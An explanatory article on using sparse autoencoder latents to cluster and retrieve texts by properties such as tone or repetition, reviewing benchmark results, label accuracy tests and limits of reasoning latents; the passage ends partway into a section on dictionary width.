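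Sometimes the user does want to cluster texts by subject. In an earlier application, *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders*, Molinari, Shao and colleagues (2024) grouped US companies by what they do, using 27,888 annual reports from 1996 to 2020. The reader model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the autoencoder had 131,072 latents. They kept all the latents and summed each one's activations over each report. They then reduced these sums to 4,000 dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most.

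Molinari and colleagues also used a different clustering algorithm. It computed the cosine distance between every two companies in a given year and built a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the companies with the smallest total distance. It then removed every link longer than a cutoff, which split the tree into clusters. To test the clusters, they checked whether the share prices of companies in the same cluster moved together.

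| Method | Average correlation of monthly returns within clusters |
|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.359 |
| Standard industry codes | 0.231 |
| Best dense embeddings | 0.219 |
| All companies together | 0.161 |

In a second version, they chose each year's cutoff using only the previous five years. The correlation was then 0.385 according to the main results and 0.391 according to the appendix. Either figure suggests that the advantage doesn't depend on choosing the cutoff with later data.

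It is less clear that the improvement came from the latents. Molinari and colleagues clustered the dense embeddings with a different algorithm, which compressed them to six or seven dimensions and then applied spectral clustering. Their score also weights every cluster equally regardless of size, which may favor a method that produces many small, tight clusters. Results were mixed in a simulated trading strategy that ignored transaction costs. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 12.18 with the original SAE clusters, 10.57 with the best dense embeddings, and 9.69 with the second version of the SAE clusters.

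Principal component analysis also makes the clusters harder to explain, because each new dimension mixes many latents. Molinari and colleagues worked around this by setting one latent at a time to zero and measuring how much the distances within a cluster changed. In the median cluster, 5% of latents accounted for at least half of the total effect. They call this very sparse, but 5% of the full dictionary would be about 6,500 latents, far too many for a person to read through to understand one cluster.

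### Why the method failed on tweets

Jiang and colleagues also tried targeted clustering on two labelled Twitter datasets, one for sentiment and one for emotion. They kept only the latents about sentiment or emotion and compared the resulting clusters with the labels. No combination of keyphrases and k that they tried produced clusters that matched the labels well, and dense embeddings failed too. Models trained to recognise sentiment or emotion do well on these tasks, so the tweets contain the necessary information.

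A possible reason, according to Nick and Lily, is that every latent counts equally in the comparison, even though neither Llama nor the autoencoder was trained to make shared latents a measure of how similar two texts are. If the autoencoder has many latents for sadness and few for surprise, the algorithm may separate kinds of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise. Suppose one tweet activates only latents for grief and crying, another only latents for loneliness and regret, and a third only a latent for surprise. Every pair has a Jaccard similarity of 0, although a person would group the first two together.

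Tweets may make this worse because they are short. At about 121 active latents per token, a 20-token tweet activates at most about 2,400 different latents. If a filter keeps one latent in 300, and the selected latents are about as common as the rest, the tweet is left with eight or fewer. One stray activation can then noticeably change its similarity to all other tweets. A longer answer leaves more latents to compare.

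Separate evidence suggests that overlap between sets of latents doesn't follow human ideas of similarity very closely. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, computed Jaccard similarities between single words, such as kinds of bird, and clustered the words into as many groups as there were human categories. The clusters broadly reflected those categories, but no better than clusters based on the cosine similarity of the model's hidden states. In many settings, the best SAE result was worse than the best hidden-state result. The overlap also had almost no relation to how typical people consider each member of a category, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

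Bolik and colleagues also found that putting adjectives before a noun switched off some of the noun's original latents. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on "shovel" should stay active when "yellow" adds its own. The set of active latents therefore changed more than the meaning did. This means two texts can share a property even when the latent that represents it in one is inactive in the other.

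Their main results come from a Gemma 3 model with only 270 million parameters, and they used all the latents without filtering for a property. A latent also has many more chances to fire in a whole text than on a single word, so max-pooling may hide some of these losses. In a looser check on 30,000 snippets from the Pile, overlapping latents still produced sensible groups, including one about political conferences.

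## How can texts be retrieved because they have a property, not because they mention it?

Property-based retrieval ranks texts by whether they have a property, such as hedging, rather than whether they discuss it. Jiang and colleagues searched for chatbot answers that repeat themselves or seem "stuck in a loop". A dense embedding from OpenAI returned texts about chatbots and their faults, including one about how "the context memory is getting corrupted", while the SAE embedding returned answers that loop. The first, in French, repeated "de la peur et de la peur", the second kept listing the same diced tomato and onion, and the third an album called *The Best of Ted Legends*.

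Dense search favors texts that mention the property because it compares the query directly with each text. The query is a sentence about loops, so the nearest texts are also about loops, or at least about chatbots. An answer that repeats a line about tomatoes has the property, but it is far from the query because it is mostly about tomatoes. The SAE method compares the query with the latents' labels instead. A dense embedding can match the query to a label about loops, as it does with keyphrases in targeted clustering. The activations of the matching latents then indicate which texts have the property.

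The contrast is less sharp in a second example, a search for answers that lay out their reasoning in clear steps. Dense search ranked a relevant answer first, but that answer announced its "step-by-step reasoning" in the opening line. The second dense result discussed how to design models whose decisions people can understand. The SAE results contained reasoning without depending on that phrase. The top one was nonsense, since it relied on a "formula for the number of half-siblings in a family" to work out how many brothers David has, but it matched the search because its reasoning was visible.

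### How the texts get their scores

The method has three steps, one of them optional:

1. Software embeds the query and all the labels with a dense embedding model and takes the latents with the most similar labels as candidates.
2. A language model can then read the candidates' labels, drop the irrelevant ones and rank the rest. Its instructions define a relevant latent as one that is likely to appear in a text that fulfils the query.
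3. Each text gets a score, which is a weighted sum of its activations on the chosen latents.

For the loop query, the top three latents had almost the same label. One was "Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop", and the other two differed by a few words. Without the second step, which reorders the latents, the search takes less compute and is slightly less accurate. Users can also reorder the latents themselves by reading the labels.

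If vᵢ is a text's max-pooled activation on latent i and wᵢ is that latent's weight, the score is

s = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_m v_m

A setting called the temperature, T, controls how evenly the weights are spread. The standard formula of this kind is the softmax. It serves here as an illustration, and the exact weighting in the experiments may differ. If rᵢ is the relevance of latent i to the query, the softmax weight is

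wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/T) / (exp(r₁/T) + exp(r₂/T) + … + exp(r_m/T))

Suppose three latents have relevance 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Text A activates only the first latent, with a strength of 5. Text B activates the second with a strength of 6 and the third with a strength of 4.

| Temperature | Weights of the three latents | Score of text A | Score of text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
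| 0.2 | 0.55, 0.33, 0.12 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

At the lowest temperature, the search depends almost entirely on one latent. For searches that use only one latent, the *InterpEmbed* package has a function that lists the texts with the highest activations on it. At the highest temperature, the three latents count almost equally, and text B moves above text A in the ranking.

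In the experiments, a temperature of 0.01 did badly on every dataset. Nick and Lily think this is because the labels are noisy and most latents are narrower than the queries. A query about hedging, for example, might need one latent for "perhaps", another for disclaimers and a third for polite softening. Labels can also be too similar to choose between. The Goodfire dictionary has 537 latents with the identical label "Offensive request from the user", so neither a dense embedding nor a language model can use the label to pick the best one.

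The best temperature varied by dataset. Lower values worked better for chatbot prompts, reasoning traces, biology abstracts and short stories, and higher values for chatbot responses and the Pile. Nick and Lily suggest that the autoencoder learned many latents for chat because it trained on chat, so there are more good latents to add up. That fits the result for responses, but not for prompts, which also come from chats but did better at low temperatures, or for the Pile, which is mostly not chat but did better at high ones.

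A weighted sum also has two limits that changing the temperature doesn't remove. Each latent is weighted by how relevant it seems, but some latents may generally fire more strongly than others, and those will influence the ranking more than their weights alone would. The sum also only adds evidence that something is present, so it can handle a query for something missing, such as answers without a disclaimer, only if some latent fires on the absence.

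### The benchmark

Standard retrieval benchmarks mostly test whether a system finds the passage that answers a question. Ravfogel and colleagues had already tested searches by description, where "a company which is a part of another company" should find a particular subsidiary. Jiang and colleagues wanted more abstract properties, so they built their own benchmark from six datasets of 10,000 texts each:

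- prompts that people typed into Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots
- chatbot responses from the same site
- reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its working before it answers
- documents from the Pile
- abstracts of biology papers
- short stories from Reddit

Each dataset has 30 to 50 handwritten queries, based on what someone working with such texts might want to find. For the reasoning traces, one query is for cases where the model identifies a trap in the problem, and another is for cases where it states that it lacks information. For the stories, one query is for a light-hearted tone in the middle of dark events.

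Many of the queries are closer to ordinary subject search, such as those for abstracts that mention human or clinical trials, or for stories with a character who has lost their memory. A text that mentions these things usually has the property as well. The benchmark averages therefore mix these queries with the kind for which the loop example shows a clear advantage.

An LLM judge supplied the correct answers. It read each text with a batch of queries and returned a 1 for every query that was "applicable" to the text and a 0 for the rest. Each dataset had 10,000 texts and 30 to 50 queries, so the judge gave 300,000 to 500,000 labels per dataset. For the separate task of comparing two datasets, Jiang and colleagues told their judge to write several sentences of reasoning and to answer "no" when unsure. The retrieval judge had neither instruction, so its labels are probably noisier. Random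 errors would lower every method's score, but errors that favour one method would matter more.

The SAE method had six competitors:

- **OpenAI** ranks texts by the cosine similarity between their dense embeddings and the query's, using text-embedding-3-large.
- **Gemini** does the same with Google's gemini-embedding-001 in its retrieval mode.
- **Qwen** uses Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an instruction-tuned embedding model, with an instruction to retrieve texts that have the property in the query.
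- **BM25+LLM** is keyword search. A language model first turns the query into key phrases that matching texts are likely to contain.
- **OpenAI+LLM** has a language model write short examples of text with the property. It searches for each example with the OpenAI embedding and merges the rankings.
- **Gemini+LLM** does this with the Gemini embedding.

The last two are the strongest alternatives, because they also avoid comparing a description with a text. The language model is instructed to write phrases as they would appear in a matching text, without repeating the query. A search for hedging then becomes a search for sentences like "It may be worth considering", which a hedged answer could resemble even though it doesn't resemble the word "hedging". This technique is a form of query expansion.

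### Mean average precision

The main measure is mean average precision, or MAP. For one query, suppose R texts in the collection are relevant, and a method ranks them at positions k₁ to k_R. Average precision is

AP = (P(k₁) + P(k₂) + … + P(k_R)) / R

where P(k) is the share of the first k results that are relevant. If there are three relevant texts and they come first, third and sixth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3, or 0.72. If they come eighth, ninth and tenth, it is (1/8 + 2/9 + 3/10)/3, or 0.22. A perfect ranking scores 1. MAP is the mean over all the queries for a dataset.

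Queries for common properties are easier than queries for rare ones, and the benchmark doesn't apply the correction for guessing that Jiang and colleagues used when they predicted latents from dense embeddings. MAP is therefore useful for comparing two methods on the same dataset, but a higher score on abstracts than on prompts doesn't show that a method works better on abstracts.

The measure also counts every relevant text, even those ranked thousands of places down the list. Someone who plans to read only ten results may care more about precision at 10, the share of those ten that are relevant.

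### Results for whole datasets

The table gives the MAP for OpenAI+LLM, which was the strongest baseline, for the SAE method, and for a combination of the two.

| Dataset | OpenAI+LLM | SAE | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
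| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The SAE method was clearly better on responses, reasoning traces and stories, clearly worse on prompts, and nearly tied on the other two datasets. Its average score over all six was 0.438, compared with 0.416 for OpenAI+LLM. Jiang and colleagues write in their ICML abstract that SAE embeddings "outperform dense embeddings on property-based retrieval", which is true on average but not for prompts.

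Precision at 10, the share of the first ten results that are relevant, gives a different comparison from MAP on two datasets. On the Pile, where the MAP scores were nearly equal, the SAE method scored 83.2% and OpenAI+LLM scored 74.0%. On biology abstracts, the SAE method scored lower than OpenAI+LLM, at 77.3% compared with 81.7%.

Jiang and colleagues write that the method works better on responses, reasoning traces and the Pile because these resemble the chats the autoencoder was trained on. The table supports this only partly. Prompts make up half of any chat, yet they were the only dataset with a clear loss, while Reddit stories had the second-largest gain. New labels based on the Pile and on chats improved results for similar datasets, so the labelling data may matter as well as the training data.

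Nick and Lily also suggest that the gain on reasoning traces is large because traces can be long and convoluted, so a dense embedding of a whole trace may lose a brief property that max-pooling keeps. Nobody has tested this by changing the pooling rule. They told a reader who asked that they chose the maximum because they cared about the greatest extent to which a property appears, and that they had not thoroughly investigated other rules.

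The results depend on settings that Jiang and colleagues chose using the benchmark itself. They tried temperatures from 0.01 to 1.5 and between 1 and 20 example phrases, then chose a temperature of 0.2 and 18 phrases, which gave the best average MAP over the six datasets. Both methods were tuned on the benchmark, and tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting. But the SAE method is sensitive to the temperature, and someone with a new collection has no judged texts for choosing it, so they may get lower scores than those in the table.

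The dense models in the benchmark date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest baseline uses the oldest of them. There doesn't seem to be a published rerun with embedding models from 2026, so it is unknown whether the SAE method would still have the higher average. Its lead is only 0.022, which a better embedding model could erase. The SAE method also takes more compute, because a 70-billion-parameter reader model has to process every text.

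### Combining two rankings

Combining the SAE and dense rankings worked better than using either alone on five of the six datasets. The combined method's average MAP was 0.492, 0.054 higher than the SAE method's. Adding the dense ranking to the SAE ranking raised the average more than twice as much as switching from the dense ranking to the SAE ranking did.

Jiang and colleagues combined the rankings with reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only each text's positions in the two lists. In the usual version, a text in position r₁ on one list and r₂ on the other gets the score

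1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂)

Using positions means that cosine similarities and sums of activations don't have to be on the same scale. The formula favours texts that rank high on both lists. A text in 50th place on both scores 0.0182, more than the 0.0165 for a text that is first on one list and last of 10,000 on the other.

Fusion helps most when the two methods make different mistakes. Jiang and colleagues compared how the methods ranked the relevant texts, giving more weight to the top of the list, and found that the SAE ranking differed more from the other rankings than those did from one another. Because the researchers left out the irrelevant texts, this comparison shows that the methods tend to find different relevant texts first.

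On reasoning traces, the combination scored 0.396, below the SAE method's 0.409, although the paper describes the combination as better than any individual method. Fusion weights both lists equally, and the dense ranking was much weaker on these traces. For the first ten results, the combination and the SAE method were practically equal, at 63.0% and 62.7%.

Finally, a language model can read and reorder the top 50 results. This hardly changes the MAP, because most relevant texts rank below the top 50, but it helps a user who reads only the first page. On five datasets, it raised the combined method's precision at 10 to between 92.0% and 96.2%. Some of that improvement may not be real. Jiang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for most of their language-model tasks, and if it both reordered and judged the results, the scores partly measure its consistency with itself.

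Reordering made almost no difference on reasoning traces, where precision stayed at about 63%. Rare properties could explain some of this, because no method can exceed 40% precision on a query if only four traces in the collection have the property.

### Which queries gain and which lose

The methods differ much more on some queries than they do on average. For each dataset, Jiang and colleagues list the three queries with the biggest gains over OpenAI+LLM and the three with the biggest losses, using the best settings for that dataset. The next table shows some of these queries, with the average precision of each method and the label of the top latent.

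| Query | Label of the top latent | OpenAI+LLM | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt mixes languages | User's turn to speak in multi-language conversations | 0.235 | 0.810 |
| Prompt includes emojis | Emoji and special Unicode characters used for emotional expression | 0.066 | 0.480 |
| Response is repetitive or looping | Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop | 0.129 | 0.532 |
| Trace describes a visual picture of the problem | Creating mental images or visualizations in the mind | 0.192 | 0.667 |
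| Pile text has a question-and-answer format | Question-and-answer sequences in dialogue | 0.513 | 0.945 |
| Prompt asks for fiction | Requesting creative generation or writing | 0.719 | 0.110 |
| Prompt asks a philosophical question | Fundamental philosophical or existential questions being posed | 0.577 | 0.114 |
| Pile text includes a programming question | The user is asking for mathematical or programming explanations | 0.759 | 0.197 |
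| Response is concise | Instructions requesting brief or concise responses | 0.657 | 0.434 |
| Story includes an AI or robot | References to artificial intelligence as a technology or concept | 0.579 | 0.267 |

Most of the gains in this selection involve a text's form. A text about anything can mix languages, contain emojis or repeat itself, so no set of example phrases can represent all such texts. Each example also introduces its own subject. For the loop query, one of the language model's examples repeated "The sky is blue", and the top result for OpenAI+LLM was "Grass is green." The embedding apparently captured the kind of statement but not the repetition.

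The SAE method also did much better on two ordinary subjects, time travel in stories (0.721 compared with 0.386) and drug development in abstracts (0.855 compared with 0.601), so form doesn't account for every gain.

Query expansion tends to do better when the examples are easy to write. Requests for a story or a joke often use similar words, so a language model can produce phrases that closely resemble real prompts. The query for jokes and other humour scored 0.860 with OpenAI+LLM and 0.443 with the SAE method. For fiction, the SAE method scored 0.110, which may be little better than chance, since a random ranking would score about the same if a tenth of the prompts asked for fiction.

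Several losses seem to come from a poor match between the query and the available latents. The top latent for fiction is labeled as covering any creative writing, so it could also fire on requests for poems or slogans. The top latent for a story with a robot in it has a label about AI as a technology rather than a robot as a character. For anger in the Pile, the query was about hostile language but the top label described hostile actions, and average precision fell from 0.462 to 0.176.

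The query for concise responses has the problem that the method is meant to avoid, because its top latent, according to the label, responds to instructions that ask for brevity, which a concise answer need not contain. Concision is also hard for a max-pooled embedding to represent, because it is a property of the whole text rather than of any particular token. Max-pooling is also biased towards longer texts, which will tend to push short answers down the list.

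Average precision also fell in some cases where the label fitted the query. The label for philosophical questions nearly paraphrases Jiang and colleagues' query, yet average precision fell from 0.577 to 0.114. For sexually explicit passages in the Pile, the top label was "Sexually explicit erotic narrative passages", and average precision fell from 0.436 to 0.063. Goodfire's removal of toxic latents may have contributed to the drop for sexually explicit passages, but it can't explain the drop for philosophical questions. Either the latents with fitting labels activate on the wrong texts and miss the right ones, or other latents in the weighted sum outweigh them.

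## Do the latents detect what their labels say?

A user who filters latents by label sees few of the texts behind each label and has to trust it. Tests suggest that many labels are roughly right, at least for common properties. But some latents activate on texts that lack the labeled property, and others don't activate on texts that have it. Latents that seem to detect reasoning often respond to a few words typical of reasoning.

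### False alarms and missed cases

When Jiang and colleagues searched short stories for spirits that take over another person's body, the top latent had the label "Possession (both ownership and supernatural control)". The two meanings share little besides the word, so a story about a disputed inheritance might activate the same latent. This label covers both meanings, but if the labelling model had been given only ghost stories as examples, it might have written "supernatural possession". The inheritance story would then be a false alarm, which is a text that activates the latent without having the property in the label. A missed case is a text that has the property but doesn't activate the latent.

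Suppose 100 of 1,000 chatbot answers hedge, and a latent with the label "hedging" fires on 80 answers:

| | Latent fires | Latent is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer hedges | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Answer doesn't hedge | 20 | 880 | 900 |

Precision is the share of firings that are correct, and recall is the share of hedged answers that the latent finds. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

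precision = 60/80 = 0.75

recall = 60/100 = 0.60

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

Simple accuracy would be misleading here. The latent is correct on 94% of answers, but one that never fired would be correct on 90%.

False alarms do the most visible harm in retrieval because strong ones rank at the top of the results. Missed cases rank far down, which matters mainly to someone who needs every hedged answer. Summing the activations of several latents can recover some missed cases, since a text needs to activate only one of the latents.

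Clustering doesn't rank texts and has to put every text in some group, so both missed cases and false alarms matter. It also ignores activation strength, so a weak stray activation counts as much as a strong one. If two answers should share four latents and one latent fails to fire in one answer, their Jaccard similarity falls from 1 to 0.75. A stray fifth latent in one answer would lower it to 0.8 instead. Missed cases are the bigger problem for short texts, because they can leave a text with none of the selected latents. False alarms are worst when they follow a pattern. For example, a latent that fires on the word "possession" could put ghost stories and property disputes in the same cluster.

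### How Jiang and colleagues tested the labels

Jiang and colleagues compared latents with an LLM judge's classifications on three sets of 1,000 texts: documents from the Pile, biology abstracts, and GPT-5's answers to Chatbot Arena prompts. For each set, they drew 100 latents at random from those active in more than 10% of the texts. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text by whether it had the property in each latent's label, and the researchers calculated an F1 score for each latent against those classifications. They did this with two reader models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. As far as they know, the two models' autoencoders have the same design, dictionary width and kind of training data.

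In one version of the test, a language model wrote new labels from examples in each set. The larger reader's latents had a clearly higher median F1 than the smaller reader's on GPT-5's answers, which resemble the chats in the training data. The difference was not significant on the Pile or the abstracts.

The other version kept Goodfire's existing labels, which came from chats. For the larger reader, the F1 scores had a similar distribution in all three sets. The smaller reader's scores were also fairly stable but more spread out. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the labels transfer reasonably well to other kinds of text. They also conclude that raising F1 will require changing the autoencoders, because a bigger reader isn't enough.

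Similar scores across datasets could still be mediocre, and the appendix charts the scores without stating averages. Random firing also produces a higher F1 for common properties. A latent that fires at random on half of the texts has an F1 of about 0.5 for a property present in half of them, but if both shares are a tenth, F1 is about 0.1. The test left out latents active in 10% of the texts or fewer, which may include many of those for rare faults such as repetitive loops. Since F1 combines false alarms and missed cases, the test doesn't show which are more common.

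In another test, Jiang and colleagues had a language model answer the same questions in different tones and found the latents whose frequency changed most. GPT-5 then compared their labels with the intended tone, scoring 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The top five latents averaged 0.8 for tones and 0.75 in a similar test with film genres. For a casual tone, one top label was "Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns". For an organised tone, which required answers in the form of an FAQ, one was "Q/A transition points in educational content", which scored 0.5. For an imaginative tone, one label was about groups gathering to share stories, which scored 0. A user who filtered for "imaginative" by label could easily miss that latent, even though its frequency changed with the tone.

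Jiang and colleagues don't assume the labels are accurate either. When they compare datasets, they rewrite the labels of the 200 latents that differ most. They then warn the language model summarising the results that "some features are not accurate" and tell it to ignore any label that doesn't fit the marked text.

New labels also improved retrieval on datasets similar to the texts they were based on, so someone with an unusual collection should probably start by relabelling the latents on a sample of it. But relabelling only changes which latents the filter selects, not which texts activate them, so it can't recover a case that no latent detects.

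### Missed cases that the examples don't reveal

Labelling starts from passages that activate a latent, so it is much better at showing what the latent detects than what it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for missed cases without using labels. They gave a language model 15 short passages that activated a latent and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. If the new passages were generated from a label instead, a low score could mean either that the latent is unreliable or that the label is too broad.

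They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the new passages. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

A low score could also mean that the language model wrote poor passages. To check this, human annotators compared new passages with real examples without knowing where each came from. They rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

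The 6% may be too low for stylistic properties. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents but kept only 2,061, excluding rare ones and those that stopped firing when their own examples were cut to about 20 tokens. A latent that needs a long passage, such as one for repetition across paragraphs, would probably not have passed that filter. *A is for Absorption* describes one known cause of missed cases, feature absorption, in which a narrower latent fires in place of a broader one on some texts.

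*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent in Gemma 2 9B labelled "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On French translations of the sentences, the AUC fell to 0.64, a failure that English examples alone would not reveal. The latent didn't fire at all on the French for "living room", and it fired less on the phrase in every other language tested than in English.

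A wrong label can also hide an accurate latent. One latent detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Filtering latents by label would miss this one in a search for Italy and include it in a search for researchers.

In their main experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether latents detect properties better than the hidden states they come from. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict the answer from a model's activations. Some probes used up to 128 latents, and others used the hidden state.

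Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on the last token's latents beat the ordinary probes on only 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooling the latents raised this to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%. Latents also gave no advantage on average when training examples were scarce or mislabelled.

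These results weaken the case for latents when a user already has labelled texts, because a probe on the hidden states will usually do as well or better. They are less relevant when a user has only a phrase such as "hedging", which isn't enough to train a probe. The reader models were also much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B.

Newer autoencoders may have fewer of these faults, but it is hard to tell from standard scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for autoencoders. Two of its measures failed several checks, and Chanin argues that researchers should stop using them. The others also varied with the random seed and did not reliably distinguish better autoencoders from worse ones. Someone choosing an autoencoder for text analysis should therefore test the latents on their own texts.

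### Do reasoning latents detect reasoning or its usual words?

Step-by-step reasoning often contains "wait", "first" and "let's". A latent that responds only to these words would separate reasoning from other text quite well, and a labelling model might reasonably describe it as a reasoning latent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) argues that the way autoencoders work makes such latents likely.

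Their argument starts from a simplified hidden state:

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue word such as "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g is random, and its squared length averages 1. It spreads evenly over m other directions and stands for the many ways of wording the same reasoning, and b is its strength. With the penalty λ on activations, the autoencoder reduces each direction's strength by λ/2 and sets anything smaller to zero. The average squared strength that survives from the second part is at most

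b² √(2/π) exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

If a = b = 1, λ = 0.5 and m = 100, the cue survives with a strength of 0.75. The other part starts with the same overall strength, but each of its 100 directions has a typical strength of 0.1, well below the cutoff of 0.25. The formula gives u = 2.5, so at most about 1.4% of that part's squared strength survives.

In this model, an autoencoder could keep the cue and lose most of the rest, even if its dictionary contains all the right directions. But the model assumes that the cue is the only thing reasoning texts have in common. If the reader model had one stable direction for backtracking, the autoencoder could keep it as easily as the direction for "wait". Ma and colleagues use the model to motivate their experiments, which are needed to determine whether autoencoders keep mainly the cue in practice.

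Researchers tested 22 combinations of language model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each, they compared max-pooled activations on passages of reasoning and on ordinary text from the Pile, and selected the 100 latents that differed most. They then inserted a few of the words or short phrases that most activated each latent into the ordinary text. This increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination.

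That range includes small effects, where the average activation rose by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest result, which makes a positive result more likely. But in the 14 combinations reported in most detail, between 23 and 66 of the 100 latents showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations. For those latents, inserting a few words is enough to cause many false alarms.

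The researchers then examined 248 latents that had not responded to the inserted words. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each one detected and wrote texts that contained no reasoning but might activate it. It also paraphrased reasoning that had activated the latent. The aim was to keep the meaning without activating the latent. The model had up to ten rounds to find at least three examples of each kind. None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

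This second result is easier to overstate than the first, because a determined search will find exceptions to almost any imperfect detector, and a few exceptions don't show how often a latent is wrong on ordinary texts. It would help to know how many latents for simpler concepts would pass the same test. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single latents and accept that information about reasoning may be spread across many. Jiang and colleagues used 500 latents for their maths clusters, so together they could carry information that no single latent does.

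Ma and colleagues want to know whether a latent represents the reader model's own reasoning, whereas someone sorting texts only needs it to detect a property of the text. A latent for "Let's break down" is useful for finding answers written as explanations, but it is a poor indicator of whether the explanation follows from its premises or whether the writer tried a second method after the first one failed.

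The clusters of maths solutions named after "First" and "Then", or "so" and "since", are therefore best understood as clusters of wording. The judge's above-chance accuracy on them is consistent with this. Its instructions included the cluster descriptions, which name the connectives, so it could sort many solutions by looking for those words.

A version of Ma and colleagues' test could settle the question by removing the connectives from the solutions in those two clusters, adding them to the solutions in the "direct, sequential calculations" cluster, and leaving every calculation unchanged. If most solutions then changed cluster, the latents would be responding to the words. No one seems to have published such a test on the maths clusters.

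Training on single tokens may be part of the problem, since Wang and colleagues' chunk-level latent for backtracking detected far more of the reworded passages than their token-level latents did.

### When language models write the labels and judge the results

In the method of Jiang and colleagues, a language model labels the latents, describes the clusters and judges the results. It can also write the keyphrases and reorder the latents. These steps often use the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. If that model applies an unusual definition of hedging, it may label and choose latents by that definition and then approve the texts they retrieve. The scores would then be high even if the texts didn't match a user's definition of hedging.

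The F1 test isn't entirely circular, because the activations come from Llama and the Goodfire autoencoder. Gemini can't change which texts activate a latent, so a badly wrong label should produce disagreement. Judge errors unrelated to the latent can also lower the scores. The risk of circularity is greatest when the labelling model and the judge make the same mistake, such as counting every medical disclaimer as a hedge.

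When Jiang and colleagues checked which properties occur together, they told the judge to count a property as present if the text has it "or is related to the feature's concept". That standard is too loose for a method meant to separate texts that have a property from texts that discuss it, because an article about hedging could count as hedged.

Several tests avoid an LLM judge:

- Kantamneni and colleagues scored their probes against labels that came with the datasets.
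- Molinari and colleagues checked their company clusters against share prices.
- Ma and colleagues measured activations directly after inserting words, although they relied on Gemini for the later search for exceptions.
- Jiang and colleagues compared their tweet clusters with existing labels for sentiment and emotion, and the clusters failed to match.

Jiang and colleagues studied the training data for Tulu 3, an open-weight chatbot, and noticed that latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with latents for "hope" in the answers. This was because many answers to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", which an ordinary text search can confirm. They then found that Tulu 3 had learned to write the sentence itself, especially for problems with several parts and a character. The latents led them to a real pattern, but a fixed phrase is easier to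 detect than a style of reasoning.

Human judgement would help most with tone and reasoning style, which have no such external check. People could judge the texts without knowing which method had found them. Having at least two people judge each text would show how far they agree on what counts as hedging. Human labels also contain errors. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and many of the disputed sentences they examined were in fact ungrammatical. In an earlier check, native English speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels.

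Checking for false alarms by hand takes much less reading than checking for missed cases. In the hedging example, a person could measure precision exactly by reading the 80 answers that activate the latent. But only 40 of the 920 answers that don't activate it hedge, so a random sample of 100 would contain about four missed cases, too few for a good estimate of recall. It would be more efficient to sample more heavily from the answers that a keyword search or dense embedding ranks highly for hedging but that don't activate the latent, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

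## How do dictionary width and feature splitting limit what clusters can distinguish?

Whoever trains an SAE chooses its dictionary width, and that width determines which differences between texts the embeddings can record. A user who clusters the embeddings can ask for more clusters, which makes the groups smaller but can't separate texts by a property that no latent represents.

Suppose a dictionary has one latent for refusals, and a user wants to separate apologetic refusals from blunt ones. If the filter keeps only that latent, every refusal has the same set of latents. Two texts with the same set have the same Jaccard similarity to every text in the collection, so spectral clustering gives them the same coordinates and has no basis for separating them. With m latents that are each present or absent, there are at most 2ᵐ different sets, or eight for three latents. Hundreds of latents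 make this limit enormous, but that doesn't help if none of them responds differently to apologetic and blunt refusals.

The latents in a wide dictionary may be so narrow that texts a person would group together have almost none in common.

### What a wider dictionary adds

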